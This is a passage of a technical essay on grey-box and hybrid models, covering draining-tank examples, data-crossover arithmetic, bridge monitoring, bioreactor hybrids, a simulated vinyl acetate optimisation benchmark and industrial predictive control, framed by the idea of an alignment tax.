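# When Transparent Grey-Box Models Are Worth Their Capability Cost for Safety

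## What grey-box models are and what their structure is meant to buy

A grey-box model is a mathematical model whose designer sets part of the structure in advance, using known laws or readable rules, and fits the rest to data. It lies between a white-box model, whose equations and parameters all come from known laws, and a black-box model, which learns from data and has little structure that a person can read or that reflects known laws. Engineers also use the term "hybrid model", mostly for a model that combines a physical equation with a learned component.

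Engineers have compared the three approaches for over thirty years, first in process control and later in weather forecasting, molecular simulation, aircraft, robots and cars. A structural prior is anything a designer builds into a model before training. Designers hope it will make the system easier to check and more reliable in conditions the training data didn't cover. Its capability cost is the performance lost to the prior, or the extra data, computing or engineering needed to match a model without it. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money a developer gives up to build a system that does what people intend. A prior's capability cost is an alignment tax when the designer accepts it for the sake of safety. If that cost is high, developers under competitive pressure have a reason to leave the prior out.

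### Where the terms come from

The grey-box vocabulary comes from system identification, the branch of control engineering that builds models of changing systems (a motor, a distillation column, a river) from records of their inputs and outputs. Sohlberg and Jacobsen (2008), in *Grey Box Modelling*, trace the idea of a "grey zone" between white-box and black-box models to the Swedish engineer Torsten Bohlin in 1991. Their rule is to avoid using data to estimate what is already known, and to check this supposed knowledge against measurements. Bohlin's later book, *Practical Grey-box Process Identification*, is about combining prior knowledge that does not change with measured responses from experiments.

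In *Approaches to Identification of Nonlinear Systems*, Lennart Ljung sorts models into shades. A white model is built from first principles through long and careful work. An off-white model uses the same equations but estimates some constants, such as a friction coefficient, from data. Smoke-grey modelling should need only high-school physics and take no more than ten minutes. Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, give the example of an immersion heater. A linear model from voltage to water temperature fails because the heat delivered depends on the square of the voltage, but a linear model that takes the squared voltage as its input may work.

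Darker shades contain less physics. A steel-grey model joins several simple models, for instance one for each combination of speed and altitude at which an aircraft flies. A slate-grey model connects standard blocks, and a black one is a flexible function such as a neural network. Schoukens and Ljung add a "pit-black" extreme, which has no fitted equation and averages the recorded cases nearest to the new one. They also observe that industry strongly prefers physical models but often cannot afford them.

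### Kinds of structure

The structure that designers impose is of several kinds, and only some of it is physics.

- Conservation laws. Mass or energy that enters a system must stay in it or leave. Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Control-Oriented System Identification*, show a network for a swinging pendulum whose equations are written in terms of energy. It trained faster than an unstructured network, and its simulated pendulum kept its energy when left to swing freely.
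- Symmetries. If turning the input round should turn the output round with it, the designer can admit only functions F for which F(γx) = γF(x), where γ is any of the chosen transformations. A theorem of Emmy Noether's connects this kind with the one above: each continuous symmetry of a physical system brings a conserved quantity with it.
- Signs of effects. Control engineers call the amount by which an output finally moves when an input rises by one unit the gain. Often they know its sign and not its size. More heat never cools the vessel.
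- Modular stages. The designer divides the task into parts with known jobs, such as detecting objects and then planning a path. The alternative is an end-to-end model, one network trained to go from raw inputs to final outputs.
- Sparsity. The designer forces most of the possible connections to zero, so that each result depends on few things. Some researchers have built language models this way to make them readable.
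- Readable intermediate steps. The model must pass its result through quantities that a person can name and, ideally, measure.

Conservation of energy is a fact about the pendulum, whereas sparsity assumes that a good solution with few connections exists. Designers impose sparsity largely so that people can read the model. A physical assumption can fail because it is false, while a restriction made for readability may leave the model unable to represent a good solution.

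### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint holds by construction. A soft one is only encouraged, by a penalty during training. Suppose that the predicted outflow q of a tank must rise with the water level h. A designer can write q = e^θ·√h and let the data choose θ. Since e^θ is positive for every θ, no data set can produce a model that breaks the rule. Alternatively, the designer can take a flexible function and add to its training error the term

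λ · Σ max(0, −q′(hᵢ))²,

which charges the model for any downward slope q′ at a list of levels hᵢ. The trained model may still slope downward at a listed level if that improves the fit enough, and between or beyond the listed levels nothing holds it back.

Sivaranjani and colleagues describe another route, which is to add the property to the fitting problem as a condition the solver must satisfy. This also gives a hard constraint, provided the condition covers every case and the solver meets it. The best-known example of a soft constraint is the physics-informed neural network, which is penalised for departing from a known differential equation. *From Grey-Box to Green-Box* (Bradley, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites two comparisons in which training with this penalty took more computation than training an ordinary network.

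Fitting the data very well is not a safe substitute for building in structure, as a counterexample from Sivaranjani and colleagues shows. They took a small linear system that is passive, which means roughly that it can never give out more energy than it has taken in and stored. They then fitted a linear model to its exact, noise-free output. The model followed the system closely but was not passive. Engineers often rely on passivity to prove that a controller is stable, and they could not have used that proof with this model.

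The drawback of a hard constraint is the same fact seen from the other side: no amount of data can overrule it.

### A draining tank

Water leaves a tank through a hole in the bottom at a rate proportional to the square root of the water level, q = k√h. In units where k = 1, the outflow is 1 at a level of 1 m, 1.414 at 2 m and 2 at 4 m. An engineer has measurements only for levels from 1 to 2 m and wants to know the outflow at 4 m.

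Without the law, the engineer might draw a straight line through the end points, q = 1 + 0.414(h − 1). This line is never more than about 1.5% too low inside the measured range, but at 4 m it gives 2.243, which is about 12% too high. The law leaves only k to fit, so one clean measurement is enough to make the prediction at 4 m exact. Schoukens and Ljung strongly advise against extrapolating any nonlinear model unless physical insight supplies the shape of the curve.

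Suppose the tank also has an overflow pipe at 3 m that the engineer doesn't know about. The pipe has the same bore as the hole and follows the same law, with height measured from the pipe's own mouth, so when the water is at 4 m the pipe carries √(4 − 3) = 1 and the true outflow is 3. The square-root law still gives 2, a third too low, and the straight line gives 2.243, a quarter too low. The cruder model is closer, but only by luck. Imposed structure that is false of the real system is called misspecification. No test on fresh data from between 1 and 2 m could have exposed it here, because the tank behaves identically in that range with or without the pipe. The law is more dangerous than the line because the engineer had good reason to believe the law at 4 m and no reason to believe the line.

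Schoukens and Ljung report on a laboratory system at Uppsala in which a pump fills an upper tank, which drains into a lower tank, which drains back to the reservoir. When the upper tank overflows, some of the water lands in the lower one. The modellers used the square-root law for both outlets, capped the levels to represent the overflow and fitted the constants. When they simulated the lower tank's level on new data, the error was 5.93%. Adding two terms meant to represent losses in the flow reduced it to 1.78%. Such losses could not explain so large an improvement, so the terms were also compensating for other faults in the model, despite their physical name. A black-box model simulated the level with an error of 4.62%, not far from that of the simple physical model. When it predicted only the next reading, four seconds ahead, from the latest measured levels, its error was 0.057%. A tiny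 error in predicting the next reading is therefore weak evidence that a model can simulate the system without new measurements.

A flexible component can hide bad physics, as the loss terms show. Kuang and Lin (2024), in *Structural Constraints for Physics-augmented Learning*, propose two conditions to prevent this. The learned part must be unable to imitate the physical part, and the best hybrid must contain the same physical parameters as the best purely physical model. They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum whose physical equation holds only for small swings. Under a moderate push, the learned part cut the mismatch on new data from 12.45% to 6.25%. Under a large push, which makes the pendulum move in a qualitatively different way, the mismatch was close to 90% for both the physical model and the hybrid. Kuang and Lin regard this as a good result because the hybrid failed visibly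 where its physics had failed. But this is useful only if somebody is monitoring the fit, and in the tank the warning would come once the water had passed 3 m.

### Transparency, verifiability and robustness

People who argue for structure often conflate three benefits, though a model can have some without the others. Transparency is how well a person can follow the way a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Verifiability is how far one can show, by proof or exhaustive check, that a system meets a written specification. Robustness to distribution shift is how well a system keeps working when the conditions of use differ from those of training.

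The straight line through the tank data is as transparent as a model can be, since it consists of two numbers, but it is 12% wrong at 4 m. The square-root law is also transparent and easy to verify. Anyone can prove that it never predicts an outflow above 2 when the level is at or below 4 m. That proof is still valid when the tank has a hidden pipe and the actual outflow is 3, because it is a proof about the model. Applying the limit to the tank also requires showing that the tank obeys the law, which can only be done by measurement or inspection.

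Opaque models can be verifiable. For example, if a neural network has thousands of weights, none of them negative, and its activation functions never decrease, its output cannot fall when an input rises. This can be proved in one line without knowing what any single weight does.

Robustness without transparency is common in engineering. A finite-element model divides a structure into many small pieces and applies known mechanics to each. Engineers use such models for loads that nobody has tested, even though no one can follow the whole calculation. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) calls these models "human-grey", meaning that they are built from knowledge but hard to understand. It puts decision trees in the opposite class, "data-grey", because they are built from data but easy to follow. The paper introduces these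 labels because "white box", which in system identification described where a model came from, has come to describe in machine learning whether people can understand the model.

### How much data it takes to do without structure

Ordinary regression theory gives a rough idea of when structure stops paying. Take two linear regression models fitted by least squares to the same N samples, with noise of variance s². The structured model has p free parameters and the unstructured one has P, a larger number. Each fitted parameter picks up a little of the noise and adds s²/N to the expected squared error of a prediction. The structured model carries a further error b², the average squared gap between the truth and the best model that its structure allows. Leaving out the noise that no model can predict, the errors are

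structured: b² + s²p/N

unstructured: s²P/N

and they are equal when

N = s²(P − p)/b².

The structured model predicts better below that number of samples, and the unstructured one predicts better above it. With s² = 1, p = 10, P = 1,000 and b² = 0.01, the crossover comes at 99,000 samples. At 10,000 samples, the structured model's error is 0.011 and the unstructured model's is 0.1. At a million, the structured model's error is still about 0.01, because more data don't reduce b², while the unstructured model's has fallen to 0.001. The crossover is very sensitive to the quality of the structure, and halving b quadruples it to 396,000 samples.

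The formula assumes that both models are linear in their parameters, that the noise is independent from sample to sample, and that the larger model is flexible enough to represent the true system. N must also be well above P, or the larger model's error will exceed s²P/N. Large neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and their parameter count is a poor measure of their flexibility, so for them the formula indicates little more than the direction of the effect.

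The formula also assumes that the test data resemble the training data, so it is no guide to performance under distribution shift. Each parameter adds s²/N to the error only on average over inputs spread like those in training. Farther out it can add many times more, because the effect of a small error in a slope grows with distance. The misspecification error, b², is also an average over the training conditions. Between 1 and 2 m, the square-root law has b² = 0 with or without the hidden pipe, so the formula puts the crossover at infinity for both tanks and predicts that the law will do better however many samples the engineer collects. But at 4 m, the law is exact only for the tank without the pipe, and its prediction for the other tank is a third too low.

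### Bridges and aircraft

Bradley and colleagues work on structural health monitoring, which uses sensor readings to judge whether a structure such as a bridge or an aircraft is sound. They compared black-box and grey-box models while varying the amount of training data. They wanted to reduce computing and therefore carbon emissions, but their results also show how the value of structure in a model changes with the amount of data. They scored the models on a scale where 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than always guessing the average. They mainly used Gaussian processes, which predict a new case from recorded cases based on how similar they are to it. The designer can build in knowledge by choosing how similarity is defined.

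A grey-box model and a black box were each used to predict how far the deck of the Tamar Bridge in England moves lengthwise, from records running from September to January. The grey-box model started with a straight-line relation between temperature and movement and learned only what that relation left unexplained. It needed less data than the black box to reach a loose error target but more to reach a strict one. To get the error below 30, the grey-box model needed the first 10% of the record and the black box needed 30%. To get it below 10, the grey-box model needed 70% and the black box still needed 30%. Bradley and colleagues give two likely reasons why the grey-box model needed more data for the strict target: the straight line did not fully describe the bridge, and removing it may have left a harder pattern to learn.

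This is an imperfect test of the crossover formula because the team added data in order of date, so more data also meant colder weather, and because the learned part of the grey-box model could correct some of the physical part's error. The choice of learner also mattered. With neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, the grey-box version reached every error target with less data.

In another case on the same bridge, the team modelled how strongly the deck shakes in the wind. They trained both models only on winds below 30 miles per hour and tested them on stronger ones. The grey-box model included a lift force that grew with the square of the wind speed and switched on only in strong winds from the north or south. The black box was less accurate at every training size from 100 to 1,000 points, because the extra data also came from winds below 30 miles per hour and gave no information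 about stronger ones. The grey-box model was slower to train because it had eleven settings to tune instead of three, and the switch made the tuning unstable.

Adding physics did not usefully reduce the data needed to predict strain in an aircraft wing. The grey-box models received forces and dynamic pressure computed from the sensor readings, while the black-box models received the raw readings. Several of those readings were already almost proportional to the strain, so there was little left to simplify. The black-box neural network did slightly better than the grey-box one at every data size. The black-box Gaussian process did better than its grey-box version with fewer than 500 data points but then got worse, while the grey-box version's error stayed at about 5.

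A simpler experiment varies only the amount of structure given to the model. Bradley and Cross (2026), in *Green Physics-Informed Machine Learning Models for Structural Health Monitoring*, fitted an artificial surface that repeats like a wave. A model given no information about the repetition needed data from 80% of the surface to reach the target error. A model given the period to within 10% needed 60%, and one given the exact period needed 20%. Most of the benefit came from moving from the approximate period to the exact one. Because the surface was artificial, this information was correct by design, which was not the case for the bridge.

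None of this shows how often structure helps. Bradley and colleagues say they chose examples where physics had already improved performance, and they tried each technique in only one engineering setting.

### Rudin's and Sutton's expectations

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in the 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that transparent models are often as accurate as black boxes. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Three if-then rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did. Rudin's general reason is that many different models are usually almost equally accurate on a limited data set, and a large enough collection of them probably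 includes one that people can read. She grants that finding it may take more computing and expert labour. In that case, developers keep the accuracy but have to do more engineering.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew the opposite lesson from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their knowledge of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. General methods based on search and learning then overtook those systems as computing became cheaper. Sutton thinks built-in knowledge also does harm in the long run, because it complicates a system in ways that make extra computing harder to use.

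In terms of the crossover formula, Rudin expects b² to be close to zero for many problems once someone has looked hard enough for the right structure. Sutton expects N to grow until even a small b² is decisive. Both can be right about different problems, depending largely on where the data come from. A chess program can play itself millions of times overnight, while a bridge provides data on only one winter a year. The kind of structure matters too. Scale made hand-written knowledge of edges and shapes obsolete, but the vision networks Sutton cites as successes still contain a symmetry, since they look for the same pattern in every part of an image.

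Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns, and Sutton's from tasks where experience was plentiful or computers could generate it. Neither covers extrapolation such as predicting the outflow at 4 m from measurements that stop at 2 m. The engineering cases provide evidence on that problem when someone ran both kinds of model outside their training conditions, and when there is a record of which one the designers kept.

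## Hybrid models of chemical and biological reactors

Some of the oldest evidence on how models behave outside their training conditions comes from chemical reactors. Engineers can account for everything that enters and leaves a reactor, but they often don't know how fast the reactions inside run, because the rates depend on a catalyst or living cells that nobody fully understands. In the standard hybrid model, the engineer writes down the conservation laws exactly, and a neural network supplies the unknown reaction rates.

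### Exact balances and learned rates

A fed-batch reactor is a tank of cells or microbes to which an operator adds nutrients during the run. Costa, Henriques and colleagues, in *A hybrid neural model for the optimization of fed-batch fermentations* (1999), describe one with a mass balance for each substance. If X, S and P are the concentrations of cells, nutrient and product, the balances are

dX/dt = μX − DX

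dS/dt = −σX + D(S_F − S)

dP/dt = πX − DP

where D is the feed flow divided by the volume of liquid in the tank, and S_F is the concentration of nutrient in the feed. The terms with D only keep account of what the feed adds and how much it dilutes the rest. All the biology is in μ, σ and π, the rates at which a gram of cells grows, consumes nutrient and makes product.

From there the engineer takes four steps:

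1. Write down the balances, including one for the volume of liquid.
2. Put a network in place of each unknown rate, with the current concentrations (and often the temperature) as its inputs.
3. Start from the first measurement of a run and solve the equations forward in time.
4. Compare the predicted concentrations with the measured ones, adjust the network's weights, and repeat.

A shortcut is to calculate the rates from successive measurements and train the network on them directly. This avoids solving the equations during training but magnifies noise. If nutrient falls by 0.5 g/L between two readings and each reading can be wrong by 0.1 g/L, the calculated rate can be wrong by 40%. Costa and colleagues note that solving the equations forward and comparing concentrations is more stable for this reason.

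The balances are a hard constraint. Suppose a tank holds 3 litres with 2 g/L of glucose, and the operator quickly adds 0.03 litres of feed containing 400 g/L. The tank now has 18 g of glucose in 3.03 litres, or 5.9 g/L. The hybrid model gives this answer however poorly its network is trained, because the calculation doesn't use the network's weights. A black-box model has to learn the effect of feeding from examples.

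*A hybrid neural network-first principles approach to process modeling* (Psichogios and Ungar, 1992) introduced this design and applied it to a fed-batch bioreactor. The hybrid model extrapolated better than a plain neural network, needed less data and was easier to interpret. *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann, Zhang and von Stosch, 2024) explains the first two advantages with a small example. An output y depends on three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and testing every combination of a high and a low value takes eight experiments. If the engineer already knows that y is proportional to x₃/(x₃ + p), the network has to learn only the effect of x₁ and x₂, and four experiments are enough. The model can also predict y at untested values of x₃, but not of x₁ and x₂, for which it still relies on an ordinary network. By the same reasoning, a hybrid reactor model should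 predict well under a new feeding schedule, which the balances describe, and less well at a new temperature, which changes the learned rates.

*Modeling chemical processes using prior knowledge and neural networks* (Thompson and Kramer, 1994) combines a simple default model of the process with a neural network that corrects its errors. Mass balances kept the combined prediction consistent, and in regions without training data the prediction relied on the default model. In tests on penicillin fermentation with sparse, noisy data, the hybrid extrapolated more reliably than a network alone.

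Adding a learned correction to a default model is safe only if the correction falls to zero away from the data. Many networks give large outputs there, and the correction then outweighs the default model. Schweidtmann and colleagues generally expect models of this kind to extrapolate poorly, and most later work on bioreactors has put the network inside the balances. Even when the correction does fall to zero, the prediction is only as good as the default model, though an engineer can check that model in advance.

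### Antibody production

Drug companies produce antibodies and similar proteins in mammalian cells, whose metabolism is too complicated for a complete physical model. *A new generation of predictive models* (Narayanan, Sokolov and colleagues, 2019) compared a hybrid model with the statistical models the industry normally used. The hybrid combined mass balances with a neural network that estimated the rates. The statistical models used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first condenses many related measurements into a few combinations. Both kinds of model had to predict a whole run from its starting conditions and operating plan.

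*Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Shahab, Destro and Braatz, 2025) reports how a hybrid model and statistical models performed outside their training range. Using data from 81 runs, the researchers trained the models on runs that yielded less than 580 mg of product per litre and tested them on runs that yielded more. The hybrid model's error rose by 5–10%, while the statistical models' error rose by 50–80%.

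Narayanan, Sokolov and colleagues' conference summary of the work, in *HyBrid Models*, gives an example of what the balances contribute. In a reactor fed glucose from the third day, the hybrid model correctly predicted that glucose would fall steadily through each day as the cells consumed it. The statistical models could not represent the feeding in a physically sensible way, so they could not predict the effect of changing its amount or timing. The hybrid model's typical error for the product was 48 mg/L, while the laboratory measurement itself was accurate only to about 30 mg/L.

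The comparison probably overstates the value of the balances. The hybrid had a flexible network and the models it was compared with were linear, so some of the difference may come from the network. The shift was also moderate, because all the runs came from the same 3.5-litre process and a run with a high yield did not necessarily have unusual settings. By 2023, three of the study's four authors worked for DataHow, a Zurich company that builds models of this kind.

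A comparison of how much data each kind of model needs supports the same conclusion. In GEN's *How hybrid models could accelerate process scaleup*, Mariana Albino describes work by Narayanan in which all the models predicted acceptably within the training range. The data-driven model needed 50 training runs, the hybrid 30 and the purely physical model 10, but the physical model was less accurate. The crossover formula predicts this order when data are scarce, as they remain in this industry. Schweidtmann and colleagues put the cost of growing mammalian cells at several hundred dollars a run, even in a 250 mL vessel. Peng, Khuat and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications*, add that skilled staff must take many of the important samples by hand, and that companies move products between sites, which leaves each site with a short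 record.

Researchers still use the hybrid design. *On the Prediction of pDNA Productivity Across Diverse Bioprocesses* (2026) trained groups of hybrid models on 11 fermentation data sets with different host cells and nutrients, then tested them on three others. Industry has been slower to adopt it. In *Hybrid modeling for biopharmaceutical processes*, Narayanan, von Stosch and colleagues (2023) still called partial least squares the industrial benchmark, and Shahab and colleagues found that most published process models had no live connection to real equipment.

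### A simulated vinyl acetate plant

Many chemical plants use models to choose their settings as well as to predict results. In real-time optimisation, software recalculates the most profitable steady settings every few hours or days. *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima* (Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings, 2026) tests whether engineers can trust learned models to choose these settings. Dow Chemical, where Bindlish works, funded the study.

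The team simulated a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of glues and paints, from ethylene, acetic acid and oxygen. The main reaction runs at the rate

r₁ = k₁ · e^(−E₁/RT) · c_ethylene^1.1 · c_oxygen^1.1 · c_acid

where T is the temperature, each c is a concentration, R is the gas constant, and k₁ and E₁ are constants of the reaction. A side reaction, with a similar law that leaves out the acid, wastes ethylene by burning it to carbon dioxide and water. The optimiser could adjust the three feeds, the share of gas that the plant recycles and the temperature. Because the plant was simulated, the team could calculate its true best settings, which earned $293 a second at 427 K. Searches from many starting points found no other peak in profit.

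The training data came from 200 random changes of the settings, with 30% held out for validation. The feeds and recycling varied by 30% either side of their best values and the temperature by 10%. The optimiser could search only within the same limits, so the models never had to extrapolate. Few real plants would allow such large disturbances, so the data were better than an engineer could normally get.

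As a control, Dake and colleagues first fitted a model with the correct form of rate law and nine unknown constants. They gave it about 0.25% of the data and started the fit far from the true values. The settings it recommended gave a profit less than 0.001% below the plant's best with perfect measurements, 0.019% below with 0.1% noise and 1.28% below with 1% noise. So the data contained enough information to find the optimum, at least for someone who knew the form of the rate law.

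The team then kept the exact mass balances but replaced the rate laws in them with neural networks. They also trained black-box models, in which one network learned all the reactor's dynamics. They trained 20 networks for each of six cases. In the table, the validation error is relative to the mean concentration, and the profit loss is the profit the simulated plant would lose by adopting the recommended settings.

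| Model | Training data | Starting weights | Noise | Validation error | Profit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Reaction rates | Random | None | 0.7% | Negligible |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | Learned from rates | None | 1.5% | Near zero only occasionally |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | Random | None | 2.2% | Large and variable |
| Hybrid | Concentrations | Random | 1% | 2.2% | Up to just over 30% |
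| Black box | Concentrations | Random | None | 4.8% | Worse than the hybrids |
| Black box | Concentrations | Random | 1% | 4.8% | Up to more than 50% |

All six cases passed the usual checks. The predicted concentrations followed the held-out data, and the 20 networks in each case gave almost the same predictions. Yet the search for the best settings reliably found the true optimum only when it used the networks trained on reaction rates. The other networks produced several false peaks in profit, and the resulting settings depended on where the search began.

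The mass balances helped, since the hybrids lost less profit than the black boxes, but knowing the form of the rate law helped far more. With 1% noise, the plant lost 1.28% of its profit using a rate law of known form with nine constants fitted to 1/400 of the data. It lost up to 30% using hybrid networks trained on the full training set.

### Why accurate models chose bad settings

Concentrations show only the accumulated effect of a reaction rate, so errors in the rate can cancel. If a reaction consumes one unit a minute, and a model's rate swings from 20% too high to 20% too low and back every minute, the model's concentration is never wrong by more than about 0.06 units, even after ten minutes, when the reaction has consumed ten units. The model would seem excellent to someone who looked only at concentrations. Dake and colleagues had the true rates to compare with the learned ones, and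 found that the learned rates grew steadily worse from the first hybrid case in the table to the fourth, although the plotted concentrations looked the same.

This kind of fit hides errors in slope, and an optimiser relies on slopes, such as how much faster the reaction runs if the temperature rises by one degree. A small ripple in a curve can change its slope a great deal. For example, suppose the true profit is 100 − x², which is highest at x = 0, and the model adds an error of 2 sin(3x). The model is never wrong by more than 2, but a search that starts at x = 5 and climbs the model's curve stops at a false peak near x = 2.3, where the true profit is only 94.6.

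A search that always finds the model's highest peak avoids part of this problem. If the predicted profit is never wrong by more than ε, the chosen settings earn at most 2ε less than the true best, because the model can overestimate their profit by ε and underestimate that of the true best by ε. Even this limit is loose when margins are thin. At its best, the simulated plant earns about $3,940 a second in revenue and keeps 7.4% of it as profit, a typical margin for a bulk chemical. A 2% error in the predicted output is worth $79 a second, or 27% of the profit, so the limit on the loss is 54% of the profit.

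The second hybrid case shows that the training method alone can make a model worse. Dake and colleagues started these networks from the weights that had found the true optimum and trained them on noise-free concentrations, but the weights moved away from their starting values. For the first half of training, the team used Adam, a standard algorithm that updates the weights after each batch of data without checking that the step has reduced the error. Adam also rescales its steps, so the first one moves nearly every weight by about the full learning rate, here 0.05, even when the weights are already almost right. The training error rose above its starting value. The team then switched to L-BFGS, which does check its steps, but it reversed only part of the increase because it started from the weights Adam had reached.

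So the networks fit the concentrations worse at the end than at the start. Although the data favoured the correct weights, the algorithm did not stay near them. A lower learning rate reduced the drift, but Dake and colleagues don't count this as a solution because it only helps someone who already has the right weights.

The networks trained on rates had an easier task because each training example gave them the correct rate for a particular temperature and set of concentrations. Errors could not cancel over time, and there were no equations to solve during training. Training took about 13 minutes instead of 12 hours. Their success also rules out two other explanations for the failures, that the networks were too small to represent the reactions and that the mass balances prevented them from finding the optimum.

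Plants rarely measure reaction rates, but engineers can estimate them. Costa and colleagues calculated rates from simulated, noise-free concentrations and trained their network on those rates. They used the network to choose the feed for a simulated ethanol fermentation and refitted the network every 15 minutes. The final product came close to the best possible even when the microbes grew 10% faster or slower than in the model. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe a version for noisy data. The engineer first estimates a separate rate for each moment, with a penalty on sudden jumps, then trains a network on the estimates. This requires measurements of every changing output. The vinyl acetate benchmark has them, so the method would be natural to try there.

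Some other remedies would not have worked. Keeping the optimiser within the region that the training data cover is a common precaution, but here the optimiser never left that region. Correcting the model's slopes with slopes measured on the plant leads to the true optimum only if the model's profit surface has the right kind of curvature there, and one hybrid's optimum was close to a saddle, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Dake and colleagues suggest building more chemistry into the learned rates, such as by requiring them to rise with temperature. Control engineers already put similar limits on gains in some refinery and polymer models.

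The paper overstates its case in two places. It claims that nothing an engineer can compute from the data would reveal the problem. The prediction error and the spread between predictions would not reveal it, but the engineer could also run the optimiser on all 20 networks from several starting points and see that the recommended settings disagree widely. That would be a good reason not to use the settings, though agreement would not prove them right. The paper also suggests that a plant might earn more with no optimisation at all. But the team had centred the training range on the true optimum, where real plants don't start, so an operator who ignored the models and stayed in the middle of the range would have lost nothing.

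These losses are financial, come from one simulated plant, and do not measure danger. Dake and colleagues also switched off the minimum production requirement, the only limit in the problem that depended on a model's predictions. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence on how often a learned model would take a plant past a safety limit. The mechanism behind the losses does carry over to safety. An optimiser chooses the settings with the highest predicted profit, and these tend to be settings where the model overestimates profit. If it were minimising cost while keeping a pressure below a limit, it would tend to choose settings where the model underestimates the pressure. An average prediction error gives those settings no special weight. Dake and colleagues recommend that anyone selling a learned model for plant optimisation first show that it can find a known optimum on a benchmark like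 theirs. A safety test could similarly check the chosen actions against known limits.

### When the learned part overrides the physics

In the vinyl acetate hybrids, the physical equations had no constants left to fit. Many other hybrids fit physical constants and a network at the same time, so the network can end up modelling effects that the physical equations should account for.

Consider a substance that decays at a rate equal to its concentration c. An engineer models it as

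dc/dt = −kc + g(c)

where k is a physical constant and g is a network. The correct answer is k = 1 and g = 0. But k = 5 and g(c) = 4c fits every measurement equally well, as does any other k with a suitable g. The data cannot show which is right. Someone who reads k as the decay constant will be wrong by a factor of five, and the extrapolation suffers too. Suppose the measurements cover concentrations from 1 to 2, and the network's output levels off at 8 above that range. At c = 4 the model predicts a decay rate of 20 − 8 = 12, when the true rate is 4. The physical law was correct and would have extrapolated perfectly without the network.

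A simple way to prevent this is to fit the physical constants first, hold them fixed, and then train the network on the remaining error. Schweidtmann and colleagues describe this as the practical approach, sometimes with a final readjustment of the constants. In the example it gives k = 1. An alternative is to train both parts together and penalise large network outputs, which favours the same answer. Both methods fit as much of the data as possible with the physical equations, which is a mistake when those equations are incomplete. If a leak also removes the substance at a rate of 0.5c, both methods give k = 1.5 and leave no error for the network to correct. The model predicts well, but k now combines the decay with the leak.

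Separating the two requires information from outside the data. *Variational Grey-Box Dynamics Matching* (Singh, Lavda and colleagues, 2026) treats the physical constants as uncertain and penalizes estimates outside a range that the designer sets on physical grounds. If laboratory tests had shown that k is close to 1, the penalty would push the estimate of k toward 1, so that the network would account for the leak, as it should. The method also uses a separate hidden variable to represent random variation in the system, so that the physical constants don't have to account for it. On simulated systems and a weather forecasting task, the method performed as well as or better than black-box models and earlier grey-box ones. However, the penalty is a soft constraint, so enough data can still pull the estimates out of the range.

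A designer can also restrict what the network can learn, which is the idea behind Kuang and Lin's rule that the learned part must be unable to imitate the physical part. One way is to withhold inputs. Dake and colleagues did not give the concentration of acetic acid to the network for the side reaction, so it could not learn a dependence that the chemistry rules out. Because this is a hard constraint, the network cannot learn the dependence even if the designer was wrong to exclude it.

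The opposite problem is a learned part that hides false physics, as the loss terms did in the Uppsala tank model. Narayanan and colleagues warn in their 2023 review that such a hybrid may need more data, extrapolate wrongly and mislead anyone who interprets it. They advise engineers to rank their knowledge by certainty, with mass balances first and empirical rules about cell growth much lower. Schweidtmann and colleagues recommend starting with only the certain knowledge, adding the rest gradually, and checking each new version against that baseline.

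Rogers and colleagues compared three models with different amounts of process knowledge in a 2023 fermentation study that Schweidtmann and colleagues review. The first model contained the minimum, the second only what the researchers were confident about, and the third everything they could take from the literature. They then used the models to predict fermentation in a larger reactor. The model with the least knowledge fitted poorly and had by far the widest uncertainty. The model with the most knowledge was less accurate than the intermediate one, yet its estimated uncertainty was lower.

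## Predictive control in refineries and polymer plants

Refineries and chemical plants also use models to adjust valves and heaters from minute to minute. Their engineers mostly left out the physics, even the mass balances that bioreactor modellers treat as certain, and used simpler models that they could still read.

Refineries and polymer plants use model predictive control. A model forecasts how the plant's outputs, such as temperatures and product quality, will respond to changes in its inputs, such as feed rates and heating. An optimiser then looks for the sequence of changes that brings the outputs closest to their targets without crossing any limit. The controller makes only the first change, then takes new measurements a minute or so later and repeats the calculation. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) dates the first industrial applications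 to 1973.

Steadier control can raise profits because a plant often earns the most when it runs right at its limits. Suppose a customer requires a purity of at least 95%, and higher purity takes more energy. If the purity swings by 2 points either way, the operator must aim for 97%. A better controller that cuts the swings to half a point lets the operator aim for 95.5%.

### Models from plant tests

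The usual model is built from plant test data and contains no chemistry. Engineers change one input by a small step, hold the others constant and record each output until it settles. The resulting curve is a step response, and its final height for a one-unit step is the gain. According to Qin and Badgwell, a plant test can run day and night for 5 to 15 days, and engineers step each input 8 to 15 times.

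To make a forecast, the model adds up the responses to all past moves. If sᵢ is the height of the curve i intervals after a one-unit step, and Δu is the size of a move, then the output's change from its starting value is

y(k) = s₁Δu(k−1) + s₂Δu(k−2) + s₃Δu(k−3) + …

For example, suppose a one-unit step raises a temperature by 0.5°C after one interval, 1°C after two and 1.25°C from the third onwards. If the controller makes two such steps, one interval apart, the model forecasts a rise of 1.5°C one interval after the second step and 2.5°C eventually.

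The controller's model treats the plant as linear, so doubling a control move doubles its predicted effect, and separate effects add up. Few plants are linear, so engineers know that the model is misspecified. The error does little harm if the plant stays close to one operating point. The controller also compares each forecast with the new measurement and shifts later forecasts by the difference, so errors don't build up as they do in a long simulation.

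Linearity also makes optimisation easier. With a linear model and a penalty on squared errors, standard software reliably finds the best moves, because the problem has no false peaks like those in the vinyl acetate benchmark.

Qin and Badgwell asked vendors how many predictive controllers they had installed, starting in mid-1999.

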